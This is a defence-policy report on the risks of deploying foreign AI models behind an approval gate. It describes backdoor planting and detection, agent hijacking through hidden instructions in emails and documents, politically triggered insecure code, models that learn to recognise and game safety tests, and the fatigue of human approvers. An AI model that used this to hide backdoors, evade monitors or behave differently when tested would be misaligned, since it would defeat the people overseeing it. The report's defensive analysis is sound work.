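The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but it gave little advantage over ordinary questioning on models that had learned it from examples and then received the stronger training against admitting it. Tools that examined the models' internal activity generally did worse than the best questioning tools, so obtaining the weights does not guarantee a government a better audit.

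Narrow aims are likely to be especially hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to be secretly loyal to a particular person or organisation. As its title indicates, auditors who could only question the models failed to detect the loyalty. A foreign state would probably want a similarly narrow loyalty, since a model that favoured the state in every conversation would soon attract attention.

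### Searching for the trigger

The most direct approach is to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, repeating this 510 times with different settings. The outputs often contain fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

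The scanner then picks out recurring strings and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the question, that sharply narrow the range of likely answers, and that push the answer far from what it would have been without them. A string that does all this is probably a trigger.

The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response. It also recovered working triggers from five of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. The Microsoft team had planted 45 of these 47 backdoors itself and downloaded the other two models from a public site. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20 per cent.

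Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is no "silver bullet". The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Zhipu's GLM-5 has more than fifty times as many. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model, and notes that the scanner does not examine an agent's stored memory or the software around the model.

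*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not depend on memorised examples. The researchers train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts. Where their activity differs most, the suspect model may be doing something unusual. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also stand out, so an inspector can narrow the search without knowing the trigger.

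The method gave useful signals on four backdoors that the team had planted and on several that other researchers had planted. In one of the team's own, which is particularly relevant to governments, the model favoured economic redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions stood about 7 standard deviations from ordinary ones, which made the backdoor detectable but was the weakest signal of the four. Prompts that triggered another backdoor, which responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, stood about 200 standard deviations away.

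Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activity close to that of a clean one, but they could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is better evidence than most detection studies provide, although a state might find a better way to evade detection. The method also has practical weaknesses. The test prompts included a few groups that the researchers chose because they were close to the triggers, and an inspector may not have a reference model known to be clean.

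Hughes and colleagues made fewer assumptions about what a defender has. They created about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean reference model. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, which a real inspector could not do. Methods that tried to construct the trigger never found it. They mostly found strings that defeat a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

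Some of the models in *ToxScreen* had no trigger phrase. They wrote negatively about one famous person in 55 to 100 per cent of the answers where that person came up, depending on the model. An inspector could discover this by asking about the right person, but a state might want to disparage any of a very large number of people, companies and countries. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection. They also warn that the most dangerous real triggers would probably depend on the model's situation rather than on particular words.

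Triggers defined by meaning have also been hard to find with other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action and wanted to find what would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

These methods can catch careless attackers and hinder competent ones, so a ministry that has the model's weights should use several of them. But their success rates come almost entirely from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, usually with already published methods. Nobody knows how often they would catch a backdoor made by an intelligence agency, which could run every public scanner on its own model and release it only after it passed.

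### What the gate adds

Suppose the ministry's model contains an undetected backdoor triggered by the name of a small town. The enemy could deliver this trigger even to a sealed network by mentioning the town in a radio message it expects the ministry to intercept and translate. If the model then requests fuel for an unlisted depot, the gate will refuse, as it would any such request.

The refusal also leaves evidence, because the log contains the blocked request and the text that came before it. That text may be the ministry's first example of an input that sets off the backdoor. Investigators can vary it to see what provokes the request again. Before the incident, they would have had to search for the trigger without an example to start from.

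The gate helps much less when a backdoor triggers a request that follows the rules, such as a normal delivery sent by a dangerous road. A developer could design a backdoor to do this, because limits on recipients and amounts are fairly predictable.

The control plane can also interfere with triggers before they reach the model. It could remove the date from prompts, or have another model reword each document. Rewording would probably break a trigger that depends on an exact string of characters, but not one that depends on meaning, such as a question about policy from a government employee. Rewording could also introduce errors into intelligence reports, where the exact words may matter.

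The gate cannot stop a backdoor that only changes the model's advice. If the name of the town makes the model drop one report from a summary, the model makes no request that the gate could block, and nobody has a reason to check the log. The ministry could have a model from a different developer summarise the same reports and compare the results, since two unrelated models are unlikely to share a trigger. But models without backdoors also differ in what they leave out, so a difference would not by itself show that a backdoor exists.

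## What tests of Chinese models have found, and the case of computer code

Backdoors that researchers have built in laboratory experiments show what a hostile developer could plant in a model. Tests of models released by Chinese companies have found poor resistance to some attacks, a political slant and, in two studies, less secure code when the prompt mentions certain people or places. Nobody appears to have publicly shown a backdoor that a state planted in a released model. Governments may know more than they publish, since the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

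### Government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Published | Models | Hijacking | Chinese government positions | How the testers ran the model |
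|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1-0528 about 12 times as likely as American models to obey an attacker | Four times as many as American models | Locally, from the weights |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No result published | 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | Not stated |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result published | No result published | On cloud machines that CAISI managed |
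| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No success with public attacks | No result published | From the weights, on CAISI's own cloud servers |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No result published | No result published | Not stated, but before the planned release of the weights |

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and documents that an agent reads. CAISI calls this "agent hijacking" when the instructions divert the agent into doing harm. An enemy could plant such instructions in messages it expects the defence ministry to intercept.

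NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Even R1-0528, the most secure of the three, was far easier to hijack than the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one test DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-step login codes in 37 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for American models.

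The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these results as proof that American AI dominates, but CAISI described them as preliminary, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, wants the world to buy American AI, so a test by a neutral country would be useful, but a gap of 37 to 4 is too wide to be explained by how the results were presented.

Weaker safety work explains the gap better than intent does. A state gains little from a weakness that any attacker can use, including its own enemies. The weakness also seems to shrink when a developer works on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, against 31 publicly known attacks delivered by email, calendar entry or document, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer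 than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

Part of the remaining gap may come from software outside the models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' protective software and the Chinese models without any, which is how a customer running the weights would get them. A ministry that downloads a model has to supply that protection itself, though its gate would provide some of it.

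The political slant, by contrast, is clearly deliberate, since Chinese rules require it. Ticong reports that 5 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading party talking points, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed a larger difference between languages when CAISI tested it with an expanded set of questions. A ministry that tests such a model only in English may therefore miss most of the slant, which matters if its analysts use the model to read Chinese documents.

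CAISI's published results do not support the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. Only the first two evaluations report on political positions, and CAISI warns against comparing their scores directly. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) covers capability and cost, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only skill at attacking computers.

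*InfoOps Bench* (2026) provides separate evidence that newer models still have the slant. It measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied 96 per cent of the time when the claims were harmless, but only 18 per cent of the time when they were factual and critical of China. Between the same two kinds of claim, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5's rose slightly.

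Running a model locally does not remove the slant, because much of it is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. But a model's host can change how it behaves. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers of the version hosted by Amazon did not. A ministry should therefore test the exact installation it will use.

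Such tests may become less informative, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models at first almost never recognised that they were being tested, but within months did so nearly as often as American ones.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

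*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political training affects work unrelated to politics, which CAISI did not test. The researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could affect the results. They gave the model 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and encryption. The basic instruction described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added phrases about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 versions of the instruction and ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

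The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open-weight model, Lawfare reported. When the code was meant for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

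In a more elaborate test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and a page for administrators, but it didn't write any code to check who a visitor was, so anyone could open the administrators' page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's site, the flaws were much milder.

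Chance probably accounts for some of the headline figure. The Tibet result rests on at most 250 answers, and the largest of 120 differences will usually look larger than it is. An AI model marked the answers, and it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 answers that a person also marked. But chance is a poor explanation of the whole pattern, because the words with the clearest effects are ones the Chinese authorities treat as sensitive.

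CrowdStrike suggested that the insecure code was a side effect known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. If political training taught DeepSeek-R1 to treat Falun Gong as something bad, the name might make the model behave worse in general, including by writing worse code. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It did not test its own explanation, but that explanation fits the evidence better than sabotage does, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose Tibetan banks and Uyghur community groups as the main targets and then leave most of their code sound.

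DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it planned a complete answer in its written reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) wrote that the security flaws also appeared only after the reasoning had ended, and took this as a sign of bias rather than poor training data. CrowdStrike's account, however, describes a change after the reasoning only for refusals. For a ministry, a refusal is less dangerous than a security flaw because somebody notices it.

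CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. It often showed the same biases more strongly than R1 did. A product can therefore inherit this behaviour from a Chinese model even if its original weights came from an American company.

### The June 2026 report on code for American users

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents that includes an entry titled *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*. The entry's text is AI-generated and carries a notice that it should not be treated as the OECD's view. Its findings come from *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen. The report calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and advertises the company's own tools for evaluating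 them.

In May 2026, the company tested four Chinese models and one American one. The main comparison used the same basic instruction as CrowdStrike's, with and without a statement that the code was for a US federal agency. With that statement, the vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

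Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the American government, but a 5 per cent change is weak evidence for that. Claude's score moved by 18 per cent in the other direction, so shifts of this size may be fairly ordinary. Only the result for Qwen3-Coder stands out.

The sample is also smaller than it first appears. The report mentions more than 2,800 trials, but Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* shows that only 1,016 of 3,389 runs were scored for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, divided among several tasks, many descriptions of the customer and two languages. The appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals. But that would mean 70 per cent of all runs were refused, and only one of the five models refused that often even when the researchers asked for software that Beijing would dislike. The chart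 of the changes shows no margins of error. It also omits the results for a phrase about a Chinese government agency that Booz Allen tested, so readers cannot tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for the American government in particular or for governments in general.

Two studies of other models suggest how much a model's code can vary without any political cause. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B different descriptions of its user and ran a scanner on 16,117 pieces of its code. The scanner found between 34 and 71 security issues per description, and 48 for a neutral user. Comparing only the worst case with the neutral user would show a 48 per cent increase, but the researchers found no systematic pattern. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus that it was a research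 librarian. Its average score for correct code fell from 0.92 to 0.67, partly because it sometimes declined to write any.

Booz Allen's evidence on refusals is stronger, although the appendix overstates it. The company wrote pairs of requests that differed only in the country named, such as a tool to detect Chinese hackers and one to detect Russian hackers. In the company's own chart, the Chinese models refused between 8 and 80 per cent of such tasks, so the appendix is wrong to claim that every Chinese model always refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one. Political training is still a convincing explanation for the refusals, because Claude refused only 2 per cent of the time and some models quoted Chinese legal restrictions when they refused.

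Fox News interviewed outside experts, who disagreed about the report. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought it had published too little evidence to support its causal claims or to generalise about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it implausible that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers on purpose. He suspected a side effect of political training and doubted that the difference was large in practice. A representative of Booz Allen said that the team had reached the Chinese models online, not on its own machines, although the report lists local hosting among the conditions it tested. Some of the effect might therefore come from the online services and disappear if a ministry ran the models on an isolated network.

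Booz Allen saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. The large differences among the four Chinese models are some evidence against a general instruction from Beijing, though a state could have approached a single company. An intelligence agency would probably not choose a trigger as obvious as the words "US federal agency", which any tester would try first. A side effect of training or the small sample is a more likely explanation for Qwen3-Coder's results than sabotage, but nobody has published the data needed to decide between these explanations.

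A ministry can reduce the risk by leaving its own name out of prompts. Heim pointed out that this is harder when agents work on existing programs, because files often begin with a notice that names their owner. The control plane could delete the notice, but a database with columns for brigades and ammunition would still identify the ministry.

### Why code is the hard case for the gate

The gate is poorly suited to stopping a flaw in the code, whatever its cause. The model's only request is to save a file, and the harm comes later, when the program runs with the ministry's own permissions.

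For example, the ministry's logistics branch wants a button that lets each depot manager download a list of the depot's stock. A programmer asks the foreign model to write the function. The model's code checks that the user has logged in, reads a depot number from the request, fetches the records for that depot and returns them as a spreadsheet, but it doesn't check that the depot is the user's own.

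The model issues a command to save the function in the project's folder, and the gate allows this because the programmer works on that project. The programmer logs in as the manager of depot 7, presses the button and gets the right list. A colleague reads the code, sees that every line does something sensible, and approves it. The ministry's software then installs the new version on the stock server. The program serves every depot, so it runs under an account that can read all their records.

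Some months later, a clerk at depot 7 changes the number in the request from 7 to 12 and receives depot 12's stock. By trying other numbers, the clerk can find out where the army is gathering fuel for an offensive. The gate doesn't stop this, because an authorised user is sending the requests to the ministry's own program. The clerk could do this even if the ministry had already deleted the model.

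Nobody could tell from the function whether the missing check was an accident. Britain's inspectors had the same difficulty with Huawei's memory errors. The sealed network helps because an attacker needs a person or a compromised machine inside it to exploit the flaw. Narrower permissions would also help. If the database itself let each manager's login read only one depot's records, the flawed function would return nothing for depot 12, even if nobody had found the mistake. But an old database may not support such rules, and somebody has to write them.

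Flawed code can also reach the ministry through its contractors, without passing the gate. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that two popular programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have incorporated models from Zhipu, and that code written for a startup may later reach a defence contractor.

A hosted model adds another risk, because whoever runs the service can add hidden instructions to the prompt without changing the weights. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) found that the two models it tested needed very little prompting to write vulnerable code.

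### How much review, scanning and testing catch

Supporters of the gate can reply that code is easier to check than advice. A program stays the same while people examine it, and they can test it on invented data before anyone depends on it. The ministry should also check code from every source. On CrowdStrike's figures, a ministry that accepted unchecked programs from the Western model would get 160 vulnerable ones per thousand, compared with 190 from DeepSeek-R1.

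| Source of 1,000 programs | Vulnerable | Left after a check that catches 90% | Left after a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western open-weight model | 160 | 16 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, neutral prompt | 190 | 19 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Tibetan control system | 272 | 27 | About 3 |

On these assumptions, one good check matters far more than the choice of model or the wording of the prompt. The reply is strong if checks catch about 90 per cent of flaws and fail independently of each other, but there is little evidence for either assumption.

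A scanner is a program that searches code for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a password written into the text. It is fast and cheap, and it works the same way whoever wrote the code. But it would probably miss the flaw in the depot function, which contains no dangerous line, because the scanner's patterns don't include the ministry's rule about who may see which depot. In the study of GPT-OSS-120B, 908 of the 916 issues the scanner flagged were low severity and none were high severity. This could mean either that the code was fairly safe or that the scanner was checking for the wrong things.

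According to Booz Allen's appendix, the flawed code in its study often passed standard scanners and code review but failed security testing. The appendix does not include counts of how many flaws each method caught. A source at the company gave Fox News examples of the flaws, which included passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and disabled security checks. Ordinary scanners look for several of these, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the flaws were well hidden.

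Another AI model can review the code, preferably one from a different developer. CrowdStrike's automated judge gives some idea of how accurate such a review might be. It agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in about 91 per cent of 85 examples, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 95 per cent. The human could also have been wrong, and any flaw that both missed would count as agreement.

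The most reliable way to find the depot flaw is a test written from the ministry's requirements by someone who has not seen the code. The tester logs in as the manager of depot 7, asks for depot 12's stock and expects a refusal. The function fails this test whether the flaw was accidental or malicious. The method works only for requirements that somebody has written down. The model should not write the tests for its own code, because it might leave out the same case from both.

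Accidental flaws vary, so different checks have a fair chance of catching them. But a hostile developer could train its model to write flaws that public scanners and review models miss. A check that catches 90 per cent of accidental flaws might then catch very few planted ones, and a second check of the same kind would add little. Tests that the ministry writes privately from its own rules would work better, because the developer cannot train the model to evade them.

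Models can write so much code that it is hard to review, even without an adversary. The five models in Booz Allen's study wrote about 460,000 lines. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need more than 1,500 hours to read them all, or about nine months of full-time work. A ministry that uses a model to write software faster will have to check most of the code automatically and have its reviewers focus on the parts that control logins, permissions and secrets.

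## The people who approve: habit, deference and persuasion

When the gate's software can't tell whether a request is harmful, it can pass the request to an officer. The recognition premise then depends on what the officer notices. An officer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them closely. One who still reads them closely may trust the model over contrary evidence or find its reasons convincing. Habit, automation bias and persuasion are different failures, and a remedy for one may do little to prevent another.

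Suppose the ministry's agents send 1,000 requests a day for approval, and 10 of them are harmful. An officer who catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests lets through one a day, or 365 a year. An officer who catches 60 per cent lets through four a day, or 1,460 a year. The ministry could tolerate that many wrong deliveries of paper, but not of ammunition.

The officer has little time for each request, since 1,000 requests at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours. The officer will also refuse some harmless requests by mistake. An error rate of only 2 per cent would block about 20 legitimate requests a day, roughly twice the number of harmful ones that even the better officer stops. Units waiting for fuel will complain about these refusals, while a harmful request that got through may go unnoticed for months, so most of the pressure on the officer is to approve.

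### Habit

The best evidence on habit comes from programmers, whose AI agents may ask them for permission dozens of times a day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

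A high approval rate does not by itself show that approvers are careless. If only 1 per cent of requests are harmful, a perfect approver will approve 99 per cent. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to plant a harmful one and check whether they reject it.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because just the text had changed. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

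Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and mistakes had no consequences for them. An officer who would be held responsible for a lost convoy would probably do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Some of the decline could have another cause, such as careless testers getting through more requests and so accounting for more of the later decisions.

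Habits can also develop over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. But the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of their code, so approvals may have risen partly because the code improved.

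People may not realise how little they check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully. But one interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. The study compares this to the way people stop noticing security warnings they see too often.

People can approve actions they never asked for even when they have few requests to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually still approved about 40 per cent of this overreach. Habit is unlikely to be the main reason, because they saw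 only 18 requests and more than a third of those were overreach. Some participants may not have recognised the overreach, and others may have liked the extra help. Because overreach is not always harmful, the result may overstate how poorly they judged the requests.

If these rates carried over to the ministry, its 10 harmful requests a day would have the following results.

| Approver | Harmful requests caught | Let through each day | Let through each year |
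|---|---|---|---|
| A careful officer (assumed) | 90% | 1 | 365 |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | About 60% | 4 | 1,460 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 8.6 | About 3,150 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 9.5 | About 3,470 |

The rates will not carry over exactly, because officers differ from paid testers and fuel orders differ from computer commands. But a ministry that assumes a 90 per cent catch rate needs evidence from its own staff, because neither experiment found a rate close to that.

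### The Patriot shootings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. The best-known military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them as friendly or hostile. In automatic mode, it fires at a threat unless an operator stops it.

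Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, describes the incidents in *Patriot Wars*. The system misidentified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew did what the Army had trained them to do. Afterwards, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any launch. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile hit the F-18.

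These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements with supposed missiles in the war. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate, 18 per cent, unacceptable. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the fighting, while Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 flights for every missile, even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once. Yet the Army had trained operators to trust the software and to rely on a largely automatic procedure suited to a heavy missile attack.

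The crews were not the only cause. The board found that the electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, and that batteries received little information from other radars. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to earlier causes in how the military bought and developed the software. Hawley puts more blame on the Army, which had reduced its crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode in 1992.

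Requiring a person's consent would not have been enough to prevent Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Patriot was not always in automatic mode during these attacks, and that an operator sometimes confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Training may not solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens. A general who asked for help after the shootings described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

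People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Navy's training favoured human judgement over the system's output. An officer who learns only to distrust the foreign model may likewise reject a correct warning that a depot is running out of fuel.

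### Experiments on deference

Accidents show that deference can kill people, but not how common deference is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

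People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Trust seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and then fall with more. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer includes following good advice. Participants had identified only about half the aircraft correctly during practice, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

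A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the first study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the others. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

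So the cadets resisted more than 90 per cent of the wrong advice, about the same as the careful officer in the table. But their test was easier than the ministry's work. The cadets could check the advice against a picture of the aircraft, while an officer may have only what the model wrote. About half the advice was also wrong, so the cadets never had a long run of good advice that could make them less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite an earlier review that found people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A model with a backdoor would be consistently accurate until the trigger appeared.

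Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' success, but the study can't prove it, and the two groups took the test three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military today (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

The best evidence against widespread deference comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of a real system that recommends targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on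 Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too much on one study.

This counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends. It is weaker evidence that they would recognise a bad recommendation, because someone can trust an AI less than a colleague and still approve its mistakes. The participants also knew they were in a study and were under no pressure to move on to the next strike. *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports of such haste were probably wrong. Approving a fuel order is also much less serious than approving a strike, so the participants' caution may not extend to most of what the ministry's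 officer sees.

### Persuasion

A model can also argue for its proposals. The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Further training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more so. These increases are relative, so if a model moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale before further training, a 51 per cent increase would raise that to about 12.

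Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less than training the model to persuade. This is a problem for a ministry because the developer controls the training. A small model would offer little protection if its developer had trained it to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive worked by getting them to supply information quickly and choose it strategically, but also made them less accurate. An officer can guard against this to some extent by checking the model's claims. If the model says that the northern depot has two days of fuel left, the officer can ask the depot. But an officer with 30 seconds for each request can't check many claims.

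Experiments on political opinions probably overstate, in some respects, how easily a model could persuade a trained official. An officer follows rules and must answer for mistakes, while participants in an experiment can change their minds about a policy without consequences. The officer also knows the subject, and many of the relevant questions have factual answers. But these advantages shrink when the model is the officer's main source of facts. An officer who wants to decide on the evidence may then be as open to a well-informed argument as a voter is. The experiments measured opinions, not approvals, so we can't use them to estimate how many more harmful requests a persuasive model would get approved.

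How long persuasion lasts matters less for an approver than for a voter. A campaign needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. An approval takes effect almost immediately, so a convoy may already be on the road if the officer who approved it has second thoughts an hour later.

### Remedies

How much a second approver helps depends on whether the two officers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent and each officer catches 60 per cent of harmful requests, an average of 1.6 of the 10 get through each day. If each catches 90 per cent, one gets through every 10 days on average. In practice, their mistakes are probably not independent, because both officers see the same screen at the end of the same long day and each may rely on the other.

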